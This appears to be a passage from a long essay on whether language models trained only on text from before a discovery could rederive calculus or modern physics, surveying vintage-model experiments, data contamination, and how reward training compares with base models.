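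A 1911 cutoff also makes the test easier than it sounds. General relativity rests on the *equivalence principle*, the idea that the effects of gravity and acceleration can't be told apart locally. Zahavy's *LLMs can't jump* (2026) dates Einstein's insight to 1907, when he was writing a review article. Einstein published the idea in that article, so a model with a 1911 cutoff could read it. The model would still have to find the right equations, which took Einstein until 1915. A calculus test with a cutoff of 1670 instead of 1665 would have the same weakness, because the model could read Barrow.

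Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) worked out a fuller procedure, which they also call the Einstein Test:

1. The developers submit the system's design and training procedure.
2. A committee of experts chooses a past breakthrough that the developers don't know about in advance, and supplies everything known before it and nothing later. The system may use no other knowledge.
3. The testers describe the problems that scientists of the time couldn't solve, without pointing to whatever later turned out to be crucial.
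4. Experts act as research assistants. If the system asks for an experiment that was feasible at the time, they give it the result.

The system passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical discovery or goes beyond it. Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues leave open how much time the system should get and how many breakthroughs it should have to reproduce. Calculus would be a convenient test because deriving it needs no laboratory and an expert can check the answer line by line.

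### Grading the answers

A model could derive part of calculus without deriving all of it, so the test uses several grades instead of pass or fail. The grades below range from what a model could copy from its training text to what nobody had printed by 1665.

| Grade | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Restates a known rule | The area under x² is x³/3 |
| 2 | Applies known rules to a new curve | Finds the area under 3x² + 5x⁷ |
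| 3 | Completes the central step when somebody leads it there | Is told to increase x by *o* in x³/3, gets x² and recognises the curve |
| 4 | States the inverse relation for curves in general and gives a reason | Argues from the thin strip |
| 5 | Uses the relation to find areas that the old rules don't cover | Finds the area under x√(1 + x²) |
| 6 | States the general method unprompted | Proposes it while working on some other problem about curves |

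*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) uses a coarser scale for physics, which runs from new solutions to new laws to new mathematical frameworks. It lists calculus as a framework and has a question mark in place of examples of AI discoveries of that kind. On this scale, calculating one new area would be a new solution, and the inverse relation would be something like a law.

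A model shouldn't get a higher grade just for coining a term like "fluxion", Newton's word for a rate of change. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that language models are very good at proposing names and definitions, but that a concept is useful to science only if it does something, such as support correct predictions.

Testers should also count the false rules that a model proposes. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) argues that there is a limit on how much probability a model can give to undiscovered truths relative to falsehoods that look equally plausible. One correct rule among a thousand false ones would be a weaker result than one among five, although a mathematician could still find the correct one by checking them all.

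### Zahavy's jump

Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects current language models to fail at inventing general relativity. He uses a division of reasoning due to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. *Deduction* works out what follows from a rule, *induction* finds a rule that fits many cases, and *abduction* proposes something new to explain a surprising result. Zahavy then argues as follows:

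1. Newton's theory of gravity had almost no errors to correct. Astronomers explained the one known anomaly, in Mercury's orbit, by an undiscovered planet.
2. Einstein therefore can't have found his theory by induction from data, and a system that learns by reducing its errors would have had no reason to look for one.
3. He can't have deduced the theory's axioms, because axioms are where deduction starts.
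4. He reached them by abduction, when he imagined what a person in free fall, or in an accelerating lift in space, would feel.
5. Language models have no physical experience to imagine with, so they can't make this "jump".

Zahavy concedes that a current model could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he also accepts that models can pick the most likely of several known explanations, as a doctor does when diagnosing symptoms.

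The history of calculus fits the first two steps well. The known areas were correct, and no experiment had contradicted them. But the third step doesn't fit, because the inverse relation isn't an axiom. It follows from the geometry and algebra of 1665 in a few lines, so a model could reach it by deduction, which Zahavy thinks models are rapidly mastering. The hard part was thinking to try that calculation. Zahavy says that mathematics needs a jump too, but only suggests that it might start from goals such as "generality or minimality". Replacing dozens of methods with one is such a goal, and mathematicians can state it in words. So his argument gives little reason to expect a model to fail at calculus in particular.

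Newton pictured curves as the paths of moving points, which is some evidence that physical imagination helps. But Leibniz started from lists of numbers, so there was another way to derive calculus.

Balani and Panda (2026) make a similar objection from physics in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*. In 1900 Max Planck proposed that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in fixed amounts, and he didn't need to imagine any bodily sensation to do so. They also cite a reply by Zheng-Xin, who notes that Richard Feynman later derived Einstein's equations largely by deduction. This is weaker evidence, since Feynman already knew which equations he was trying to reach.

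Balani and Panda think models lack something else, a physical penalty for being wrong. In their view, a system abandons a rule only if keeping it brings such a penalty, and a model with fixed weights faces none. Calculus doesn't fit this view well, because nobody had to give up a false rule to find it. Their claim that Planck had no dataset to compress is also doubtful, because Shalyt and colleagues class his early radiation formula among equations that fitted the data.

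Another reply is that there are several kinds of jump. *Abduction Without a Body?* (2026) describes one kind, the discovery that two separately developed structures are really one, and argues that a good representation can reveal this without any contact with the physical world. Calculus is a close match, since finding areas turned out to be the reverse of finding tangents. Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, separates two ways of connecting distant subjects. Sometimes people can already calculate the relevant quantities on both sides and only have to notice that they match. In 2021, for example, a trained network found a strong correlation between two kinds of measurement on knots, and mathematicians then proved a theorem that explained it. In other cases somebody has to invent a new kind of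 object first. Gangloff thinks current systems can plausibly notice matches but not invent new kinds of object, because they recombine and search among the kinds they already have.

Deriving calculus required both noticing a match between known results and forming a new concept. Cavalieri's areas for x², x³ and x⁴ are x³/3, x⁴/4 and x⁵/5, and Hudde's rule leads directly to the slopes of those, which are x², x³ and x⁴ again. A model could notice this match without any new concept. The general method does need one, which is to treat the area or slope at every point of a curve as a new curve. If a vintage model (one trained only on text from before a chosen date) noticed the match for powers and never got further, that would fit Gangloff's account. If it went on to the general method, that would be strong evidence against his claim, which he calls a bet that could lose.

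*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) tests a small part of the jump by giving models tables with a missing part to fill in. Without further conditions, three commercial models chose one of the standard completions 106 times out of 108. The researchers then added conditions that ruled out those completions and left only one correct structure. In the smallest puzzle, the missing set has to contain three elements, one that stays in place and two that swap. The three models solved 159 of 162 such puzzles, so they can abandon an obvious answer when the conditions exclude it. But the researchers supplied the conditions and the form of the answer, and they say that Einstein's leap also involved finding these. The equivalent for calculus would be to tell a model that some rule connects areas and slopes, and ask what it is.

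### Hints, leaks and a small library

The wording of the question put to the model could give away most of the discovery. Asking "How fast does the area under a curve grow?" leaves only a short calculation. Asking "Is there a connection between areas and tangents?" reveals which two things to connect. "Find a general method for areas" is fairer, since mathematicians in 1665 already wanted one. The choice of books can also be a hint, because a collection of only Archimedes, Cavalieri, Fermat and Wallis reveals which results matter.

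One check is to ask the model, in the same words, for a rule that doesn't exist, such as one that gives a curve's length from its area alone. If it confidently gives such a rule, its correct answer about areas and slopes is much weaker evidence of reasoning. Graders also know the right answer and may read it into a vague sentence, so they should have the model apply its rule to a new curve.

Later knowledge is harder to keep out. We can't just tell a current model to forget everything after 1665. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested whether a model with 20 billion weights could tell which of two theories reinterpreted the evidence, in three historical episodes and two invented ones. The model was right 87% of the time with the real names, and 48% of the time, about the same as guessing, when the researchers replaced them. The test used one fairly small model and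 only 60 trials in each condition, but the model seems to have been recalling the history, not judging the theories. Changing the names wouldn't be enough for calculus, because a current model would recognise the mathematics.

A vintage model avoids this only if its texts contain no later material. Modern editions of old books often explain them in modern terms. Thomas Heath's 1897 edition of Archimedes has a chapter on how Archimedes anticipated the integral calculus, and the 1916 English translation of Barrow's lectures includes an argument that Barrow invented calculus. Choosing texts by the date they were written isn't safe either, because the work in which Archimedes explained how he found his results was lost until 1906.

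*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks by asking models about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. If a model can answer questions about events after its cutoff, its training text includes later material. But the check works only for a model that can also answer questions about earlier events, since a model that fails on every event would appear to have no leaks. The check would also miss a single leaked footnote about areas and slopes, which could ruin a test of calculus even if it mentions no historical events. The testers would have to search the training text for the mathematics itself.

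The strictest cutoff also leaves the least text to train on. *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (2025) explains that the developers of MacBERTh, a language model for historical English, extended their collection to 1950 because even the eighteenth century has too little digitised full text for some purposes. The mathematics of 1665 is a tiny part of the surviving text, so learning to follow its arguments would barely lower a model's average loss. Much of it is also in Latin, and many of the arguments depend on diagrams that a plain transcription leaves out.

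A model that fails might therefore never have learned the algebra. The testers should check that it can expand (x + o)³, state Cavalieri's rule and find a tangent by Fermat's method before they ask it for anything new. If it can't, its failure wouldn't show whether prediction can lead to discovery. They could get more text by removing the calculus from modern writing, but traces would remain in physics, economics and computer code. Testing for a later discovery is a better compromise, because far more text survives from the years before it, and several groups have run such tests.

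## Models trained only on text from before a discovery

No one appears to have published an experiment that trained a language model on the mathematics of 1665 and asked it to derive the rules of calculus. *A Language Model from 1913* compares its own model, TypewriterLM, with four others trained on historical text, and the earliest cutoff among them is 1875. TypewriterLM's training texts begin in 1700, sixteen years after Leibniz published his calculus. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) reports that economic historians have built models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946, and it adds models trained on Polish text from before 1918. The experiments closest to a test of discovery concern physics around 1900, computer programming, the motion of the Earth and the number zero.

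### Physics from before 1900

Shalyt and colleagues note that Michael Hla's *Machina Mirabilis* (2026) attempts the test Hassabis proposed. Hla trained a model with 3.3 billion weights on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900, then gave it prompts based on the evidence behind quantum theory and relativity. His cutoff is stricter than Hassabis's 1911, because before 1900 Einstein had not published the equivalence principle or anything else on relativity.

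The quantum case shows what a real answer would involve. A hot object radiates at many frequencies. Classical physics gave every vibration at temperature T the same average energy, kT, where k is a constant. Since there is no limit to the number of high-frequency vibrations, the total energy would be infinite. Balani and Panda point out that Planck's remedy, exchanging energy only in amounts of hν (a constant times the frequency), had no place in classical mechanics. With that rule, the average energy becomes

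hν / (e^(hν/kT) − 1)

This is 95% of the classical value when hν is a tenth of kT and about 0.05% when hν is ten times kT. The high frequencies therefore contribute almost nothing, and the total is finite.

A model could write that energy comes in definite amounts without being able to work out any of this. Nineteenth-century chemists often wrote about indivisible units, and a list of puzzling observations could prompt a model to suggest something similar about energy. To check whether the model can do the reasoning, a tester could ask it how the energy at a very high frequency changes as the object heats up.

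Hla thought his model was probably "parroting words that seem plausible", and a result in *A Language Model from 1913* supports him. The base version of his model got 23.9% right on a set of difficult school science questions, about what guessing would give, since most had four options. Some of the questions use words or ideas from after 1900, so the score may understate the model's knowledge. Even so, a model this weak at school science is very unlikely to have reasoned its way to quantum theory.

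A better answer would also have been hard to interpret. Hla knew which experiments had turned out to matter, so in writing his prompts he did some of the selecting that physicists in 1900 had to do themselves. The Einstein Test forbids this kind of hint. He also used modern language models to produce instruction data (examples of how to respond to a request) and to score the answers. The examples could expose his model to later ideas even if they never mentioned Planck or Einstein, and the scoring models had been trained on modern text that includes the right answers.

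### Python for a model from 1930

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a much larger vintage model. Talkie has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose that date because works up to the end of 1930 are out of copyright in the United States.

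There were no digital computers in 1930, so Levine and colleagues tested whether talkie and smaller vintage models could learn to program. They used HumanEval, a standard set of short Python programming problems, and scored the models by pass@100. Each prompt contained a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples, followed by a description of the function to write. The vintage models did far worse than models of the same design trained on the web, which contains plenty of code. The vintage models' scores rose slowly but steadily with training computation. All their correct answers were either one simple line, such as a program that adds two inputs, or a small change to a program in the prompt.

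The most interesting success involves a cipher. The prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet. If *a* is 0 and *z* is 25, it computes

new position = (old position + 5) mod 26

where "mod 26" means the remainder after dividing by 26. The letter *w* is at 22, so it moves to 27, which leaves 1, or *b*. The model had to write the function that decodes the message. It copied the line and changed the plus to a minus. That takes *b* to 1 − 5 = −4, which is 22 on this circular alphabet, so it gives back *w*.

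Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but a model could make the same edit if it had learned only that decoding means flipping some sign. The actual line contains three plus or minus signs, because the program also has to convert letters to numbers and back, so such a model would pick the right one a third of the time. With 100 attempts, even a 3% chance of success on each would give a 95% chance of at least one correct answer.

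A harder cipher would distinguish between these explanations. Suppose the encoder multiplies each position by 3. Multiplying by 9 undoes this, because 3 × 9 = 27, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 26. Flipping a sign would not undo it. For example, the letter *e* (4) becomes 12, and 9 × 12 = 108, which leaves the original 4.

Even a correct answer to that would apply known ideas rather than discover new ones. Shift ciphers are ancient, and anyone who could do arithmetic in 1930 knew that subtraction undoes addition. Only the notation was new to the model. Still, the model learned to use a little of that notation from a few examples in a prompt, with no further training, which a system that only copied could not do.

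Levine and colleagues also trained a *modern twin* with the same design and the same amount of computation, but on web text, to find out how much the old text holds talkie back. Talkie did about as well as its twin on basic language understanding and numeracy, but worse on tests of knowledge. Removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the overall gap.

They suspect that poor transcription explains part of the rest. Every text from 1930 comes from a scan of a printed page, and older scanning software makes many mistakes. In a controlled comparison, training on such transcriptions was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. These mistakes probably do more damage in mathematics than in prose, because readers can usually guess a misread word from its sentence, but a misread exponent makes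 a formula wrong.

Levine and colleagues also suggest testing whether vintage models can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or the computing machines in Turing's 1936 paper. They report no results from such tests. They hoped to release a larger model, about as capable as GPT-3, in the summer of 2026, but in mid-September they still described it on their website as the next step.

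### How later knowledge gets in

Vintage models are "contamination-free by construction", as *Introducing talkie* calls them, only if the developers keep later text out. The output of an early version of talkie with 7 billion weights clearly included facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and his New Deal laws, which began in 1933. The full model can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues had used a program to find and remove documents with anachronistic phrases, but it missed some. Later text usually gets in through modern documents with a wrong date in the catalogue, and old books with a later introduction or footnotes.

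*A Language Model from 1913* lists smaller traces of later text, such as library stamps, notes about donors and web addresses. A model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 still writes "Digitized by Google". That phrase can't help a model discover relativity, but it shows how easily later text survives data cleaning.

Newer scanning software built on language models makes fewer mistakes than older software, but Levine and colleagues found that it sometimes inserts modern facts that weren't on the page. Developers therefore have to choose between garbled text and clean text that may be contaminated. Levine and colleagues are building their own transcription system to avoid this.

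Researchers can check a model's cutoff by measuring its loss on short descriptions of historical events. Levine and colleagues did this with nearly 5,000 events from a *New York Times* feature. Talkie's loss per byte rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. TypewriterLM's developers ran a similar test with the modern model Llama-3.1-8B as a control. Llama's loss stayed comparatively flat across the centuries, so the rise in the vintage models isn't just because descriptions of later events are harder to predict.

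Teaching a vintage model to converse is another way for modern influence to leak in, because the examples developers normally use to turn a base model into a chatbot come from modern people or modern models. Levine and colleagues took their first examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias, but then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge talkie's answers and trained talkie further on its conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. After this training, the 7-billion-weight version wrote in lists, like a web article.

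TypewriterLM's developers set a stricter rule for their examples. Every answer may contain only words from a particular passage written before 1913, plus a short list of common words such as "the" and "this", and a program discards any answer that breaks this rule. Claude Opus still wrote the questions for the first thousand examples, although people checked them. A question can reveal a discovery as easily as an answer can, so a base model is safer for this kind of test than a chatbot made from it.

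### Ancient astronomy and a moving Earth

Copernicus's theory looks like a good subject for a small experiment because it only rearranged things astronomers already knew about. In *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models*, De Bernardis (2026) tested whether a model could reach the idea of a moving Earth from older astronomy.

He first trained a model with 110 million weights on 2,851 documents from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, after filtering out astronomy. He then trained it further, mainly on English translations of works from before Copernicus, including Ptolemy's *Almagest* and Aristotle's *On the Heavens*. Both versions wrote 15 continuations of each of 112 openings, such as "Concerning the seeming retrogression of the planets, it must be said that". Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled the continuations.

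| Share of continuations that | Before the astronomy texts | After the astronomy texts |
|---|---|---|
| Mention the Earth moving | 8.3% | 5.7% |
| Clearly assert that it moves | 4.2% | 3.3% |
| Favour an Earth at rest or at the centre | 3.3% | 1.9% |
| Discuss astronomy without a clear position | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The model mentioned a moving Earth less often after training on ancient astronomy texts. If it had reasoned its way to the idea from those texts, it should have mentioned it more often. Before that training, more than four-fifths of the mentions came from openings phrased as questions, so the wording of the questions may have helped to suggest the idea. The model also often took neither side, and De Bernardis concludes that the old texts mainly taught it to hedge like a medieval scholar.

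One continuation includes the claim that "the whole earth moves on its axis, and revolves naturally about one center", but the surrounding remarks about Saturn and a fixed sphere make no sense together. De Bernardis describes such sentences as local recombinations of the model's training text, not as a theory.

They may not even be new combinations. De Bernardis couldn't find enough medieval text to teach a model English, so his general collection includes fairly recent books. He removed passages with telltale words such as "Copernicus", but a novelist can mention that the world turns without using any of them. Ptolemy and Aristotle also discuss a moving Earth in order to reject it, and the filter may have missed some of those passages.

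The model could work out the consequences of a theory. For example, Venus never appears more than about 46 degrees from the Sun. If Venus circles the Sun inside the Earth's orbit, its distance from the Sun must be about sin 46°, or 0.72, times ours. Ptolemy's system contains the same ratio, but between two circles that carry Venus around the Earth, so it doesn't fix Venus's distance from the Sun. A model that used ratios like this to place the planets in order around the Sun couldn't have done so just by repeating a stray sentence from its training text.

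In the other half of the study, De Bernardis trained Qwen2.5-7B, a modern model, a little further on the same ancient texts. This cut the share of its continuations with a Sun-centred view from 21.4% to 2.7% and raised the share with an Earth-centred view from 8.2% to 15.9%. Most of this was a change of style. The model explained the sky in premodern terms, such as celestial spheres, about twice as often as before, but the share of those explanations that put the Earth at the centre stayed at about 24%.

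After this training, Qwen still sometimes explained the Sun's yearly path by the Earth's motion, though in old-fashioned prose. Its original training data almost certainly included modern astronomy, and a little training on Ptolemy doesn't erase what it learned from that, so the explanation can't be counted as a discovery. De Bernardis doesn't claim that either model discovered anything, and the small one couldn't sustain an argument for three sentences.

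### A world without zero

Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026), in *Nothing from Something*, avoided the problem of old books by inventing a very small body of mathematics. They trained models on 10,000 sums with two to four single-digit numbers, such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13. None of these sums used zero or had zero as its answer. They then tested the models on sums that did, such as 3 − 3 = 0 and 2 + 6 + 0 = 8. The symbol 0 appeared in training only as the last digit of answers such as 10 and 20.

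Zeng and colleagues first trained some of the models on English web pages, because psychologists have suggested that language helps children form mathematical concepts. To keep the models from learning arithmetic from these pages as well, they turned most numbers into words and threw out pages that still contained symbols such as + or =, which left 45% of the original collection.

No model learned to handle zero, with or without English. The main models were the size of GPT-2, with 124 million weights, but two models with a billion weights also failed. The earlier training of these two had included zero, so Zeng and colleagues gave them new symbols for all the digits. The main models could do new sums that didn't involve zero, so they hadn't simply failed to learn arithmetic.

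A person could have worked out zero from these examples. They could guess from 5 + 5 = 10, 5 + 6 = 11 and 5 + 7 = 12 that the round symbol stands for whatever comes just before 1, and try it as the answer to 3 − 3. But training also taught the models not to give that answer. None of the answers they saw began with a 0, so giving any probability to a 0 in that position only increased their loss.

This can't be the whole explanation. When Zeng and colleagues repeated the experiment with each of the other digits held out, the models generalised much more easily to digits in the middle of the range, such as 4 and 5. The hardest were 0 and 9, or 0 and 7 in a number system with only eight digits. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the models can fill gaps between familiar numbers but not go beyond the ends of the range. In the models' internal representations, a held-out 4 or 5 resembles more of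 the other digits than 0 or 9 does, which supports this interpretation.

When 64 of the 10,000 training sums involved zero, the model that had learned English got more than 60% of the test sums right, and with 1,024 it got more than 90%. It needed about half as many examples as the model without English. Language therefore helped the models learn zero from examples, but did not help them discover it without any. The 64 sums are less than 1% of the training set, so a small leak could greatly change the result of a test like this.

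Nobody gave the same sums to people who had never learned about zero. The models also had to answer immediately, without writing out any working. Zeng and colleagues note that written working greatly improves arithmetic in other models, but they didn't try it here.

### Fodor's argument

Zeng and colleagues connect their experiment to an old dispute about whether anyone can learn a more powerful system of concepts than the one they have. The psychologist Jean Piaget thought that children do this as they grow up, moving from one stage of reasoning to a stronger one. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought it was impossible. His argument goes roughly like this:

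1. To learn a concept, you have to form a hypothesis that involves it and check the hypothesis against your experience.
2. You can only form hypotheses from concepts you already have.
3. So you can never learn a concept that your present concepts can't express.

If this argument is right, it applies to people as much as to language models. People did arrive at zero and calculus, so either the argument is wrong or their earlier concepts could already express both.

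The second option is convincing for these two cases. Anyone who understands addition can express zero as the number that leaves every number unchanged when you add it. The slope of a curve at a point is the value that the slopes between nearby points approach, and mathematicians eventually defined "approach" using only ordinary arithmetic, "for every" and "there is". Neither concept was out of reach in Fodor's sense. The models' failure with zero therefore doesn't support his argument, which also gives no reason to expect a model to fail at calculus.

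The psychologist Susan Carey rejects Fodor's conclusion. She thinks people cross such gaps by using symbols before they know what the symbols mean. Many children can recite the numbers up to ten but can't hand over four toys when asked. They learn what "one", "two", "three" and "four" mean in turn, and then suddenly manage the larger numbers too. On Carey's account, the memorised words are placeholders, and the child fills in their meanings later. A language model can use an enormous number of symbols before it grasps them, so her theory is more encouraging for models than Fodor's.

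The first step of Fodor's argument also fits neural networks badly. The network that learned to add on a clock started with random weights and ended up representing numbers as rotations, without ever stating a hypothesis and checking it. Fodor could answer that a network of that design was always able to represent rotations, so it gained no new power. But in that sense a large language model may already be able to represent calculus too, and the question becomes whether training or reasoning ever leads it to do so.

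### Hiding the answer from current models

Vintage models are weak because so little old text survives. Shalyt and colleagues suggest another approach, which is to put a capable modern system in an artificial world with hidden laws and see whether it can find a simple theory of that world. They think that if AI systems succeed both there and in historical tests, but still find no new physics in the real world, the remaining theories may be too complicated or impossible to test. In a related approach, *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) divides the path from observations to theory, as in Kepler's and Einstein's work, into four mental steps and tests current models on each separately.

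Testing a model on an invented world keeps the answer out of its training text, but not the method for finding it. Suppose a designer makes gravity fall off with the cube of the distance instead of the square. In our solar system, a planet twice as far from the sun takes about 2.8 times as long to orbit. In the invented world, it would take 4 times as long, assuming circular orbits. A model could work back from this to the law of force, but it would be applying Newton's reasoning, which physics textbooks explain, to a new case. To test for more than that, the designer needs a world whose laws take a form nobody has written about, and a fair way to judge whether the model's theory is good.

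Inventing a world with different physical laws doesn't work as a test for calculus. A designer can change the law of gravity, but the area under x² from 0 to x would still be x³/3, and current models have already read about calculus.

### How much failure at this scale shows

*A Language Model from 1913* gives the same school science questions to several vintage models and two models trained on modern text. All the figures are for base models.

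| Model | Training text | Weights | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hla's model | Up to 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1700 to 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| Talkie | Up to 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | Up to 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Up to 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Anachronistic questions make the vintage models look somewhat worse than they are, but most of them are still at about the level of GPT-2, which couldn't complete "Three plus five equals" in Bender and Koller's test. That failure turned out to be very weak evidence about what training on text could achieve, and a GPT-2-sized model's failure to invent quantum theory is even weaker evidence.

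Both models were also trained with much less computation than GPT-3. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. If both were trained on their texts only once, talkie's training took about 2 × 10²² operations, nearly 50 times as many as Hla's. GPT-3's training, with 175 billion weights and 300 billion tokens, took about 15 times as many as talkie's. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model comparable to the original ChatGPT. A model of that size might still discover nothing, but its failure would be much more informative than a smaller model's. No such increase is possible for the books of 1665.

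A larger model would also need many attempts, because a model with a 1% chance of success on each could still fail 100 times in a row, and a mathematician's chance might be no higher.

If the model still failed, testers would have to check that it had learned the old science and that the new idea wasn't too hard for a model of its size. For the second check, they could train a twin on the same texts plus a few accounts of the discovery, then see whether it could explain and use the idea. Talkie's modern twin doesn't quite serve this purpose, because its entire training text is different.

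The zero experiment comes closest to meeting both conditions. Its models could do the old arithmetic and learned zero once they had enough examples, so they had both the background and the capacity. This is the best evidence here that prediction alone can fail to lead a model to a simple new idea. But the models were small and had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. Even talkie, the largest of the vintage models, had further training only in following instructions and conversation, not in solving hard problems.

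## Research mathematics by models, and what training on rewards adds

The vintage models learned almost entirely by predicting old text, and none has made a discovery. The models that began to solve open mathematical problems in 2026 learned from far more text, but their developers also trained them on rewards. We need to know what the rewards added before we can use these models' results to judge what a model can learn from text.

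### Sampling, checking and reinforcing

Training on rewards starts with a model that can already write mathematics. Suppose the problem is to find the area under 3x² + 5x⁷ between 0 and 1. One round of training then goes like this:

1. The model writes several solutions, say eight, at a temperature high enough to make them differ.
2. A checking program compares each final answer with the correct one, 13/8, and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else.
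3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. If two of the eight solutions are right, the average is 0.25, so the right ones score +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25.
4. It shifts the weights to make the tokens of the solutions with positive scores more probable and those of the others less probable.
5. The changed model then writes new solutions, to this problem or to others.

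Step 3 is a simplified version of GRPO, a widely used method. Other methods estimate the average differently. When the task is to write a program, the checker runs the program on test cases instead of comparing answers.

Training on rewards is no longer imitation, because the model has no human solution to match. It gets the full reward for a correct answer even if nobody has ever written a solution like it. In next-token prediction, a correct but unusual solution has a higher loss than a common mistake if the textbook contains the mistake. But the reward is a single number for the whole solution, so if a model makes two errors that cancel out and reaches the correct answer, training makes both errors more probable.

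Training on rewards can reinforce only what the model writes. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, eight attempts have about an 8% chance of including a success. When all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, though practice on easier problems may improve its chances later. This raises the question of whether the training creates new abilities or only makes rare successes common.

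### Base models with many attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a base model solves a problem 1% of the time, a single attempt will almost always fail, but the chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts is about 92%.

Suppose a test has two problems like that, and training on rewards raises the model's success rate to 50% on one but lowers it to zero on the other. The table shows the expected pass@k before and after the training.

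| Attempts | Base model | After training on rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 25% |
| 16 | 15% | 50% |
| 256 | 92% | 50% |

The trained model is far better if it gets one attempt, but the base model overtakes it at about 69.

Yue and colleagues found curves that cross in this way. For mathematics, they used base versions of Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, and of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They compared each with a copy that other researchers had trained on rewards. The six tests ranged from the school problems of GSM8K to AIME24, a competition for strong American students. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then moved ahead. On a test called Minerva, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained copy at 128 attempts. The pattern was the same for programming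 tasks and problems with pictures, although most of the models used for those already had some training beyond prediction.

Yue and colleagues also followed one model during training. Its pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while its pass@256 fell. They conclude that this kind of training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already write but narrows the range of problems it can solve.

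If Yue and colleagues are right, much of the reasoning in current models comes from learning to predict text. Their paper shows some of the base model's correct solutions to the hardest AIME24 problems, chosen from 2,048 attempts. The solutions are long, and in them the model goes back over its own work, even though it had not been trained on rewards.

### Guesses and rare steps

Luck could explain some of these successes. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore checked the reasoning in the base model's solutions. They could judge six AIME24 problems that the model rarely solved, and they found at least one solution with correct reasoning for five of them. On GSM8K the figure was 24 out of 25. In programming, a guess has almost no chance of passing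 all the tests, and the curves crossed there too, so guessing can't explain the main result.

Memorisation is harder to rule out. The AIME24 problems date from early 2024 and Qwen2.5 came out that September, so its training text may include some of the answers.

Yue and colleagues also claim that the base model could already produce the trained models' solutions. Their evidence is *perplexity*, which is 2 to the power of the average loss in bits per token. The base model gave the trained model's solutions low perplexity, about the same as its own more typical ones. But they checked only two problems, and a few decisive steps can have little effect on an average. Suppose a solution of 2,000 tokens contains three choices that the base model would make only once in a thousand times. Together these make the solution a billion times less likely, but they add only about 30 bits to the loss, or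 0.015 bits per token, which is too little to notice in the average.

This matters most for long proofs. A base model that gets each step right half the time will complete a 20-step proof about once in a million attempts. Training that raised its success rate on each step to 95% would let it complete the proof in 36% of attempts. The trained model could then write a proof that the base model would almost never finish, even though no single step would be new. So Yue and colleagues' finding is compatible with rewards adding a great deal in research mathematics, where proofs are long.

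They also compared rewards with *distillation*, which trains a model to predict solutions written by a stronger model. A distilled 7-billion-weight model scored well above the base model at every number of attempts. Distillation is a form of imitation, so in this comparison imitation extended what the model could do, while training on rewards did not.

### Longer training

Yue and colleagues tested fairly small models with public training methods from early 2025, and left open whether much longer training could change the result. *ProRL* (2025), by researchers at the chip company NVIDIA, reports that it can. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for over 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. The trained model solved some kinds of problem that the starting model had failed in every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting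 model had been weak.

This is good evidence against a general rule that rewards can't extend a model's range. But the starting model was already distilled, so the result doesn't cleanly compare reward training with training on text alone. Repeated failures also don't prove that the starting model couldn't have found a solution. The findings in *ProRL* and those of Yue and colleagues may both hold for the training they studied. Short training on familiar mathematics could mainly sharpen existing skills, while long training on unfamiliar puzzles could build up a skill from rare partial successes.

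The research results of 2026 show what models can do when developers combine training to reproduce text with other training. They can't settle whether a model trained only to reproduce text can learn to reason, because they come from finished products or internal models that had received much more than that training.

### First Proof

A test of research ability needs problems whose solutions nobody has published. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten such problems from their own research in *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026). They kept their solutions encrypted for a short time, then posted them on 13 February.

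According to *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), the organisers of this first round let anyone work on the problems for a week, enforced no rules and graded nothing. People could therefore have helped a model as much as they liked. The round is sometimes mistakenly cited as a graded exam.

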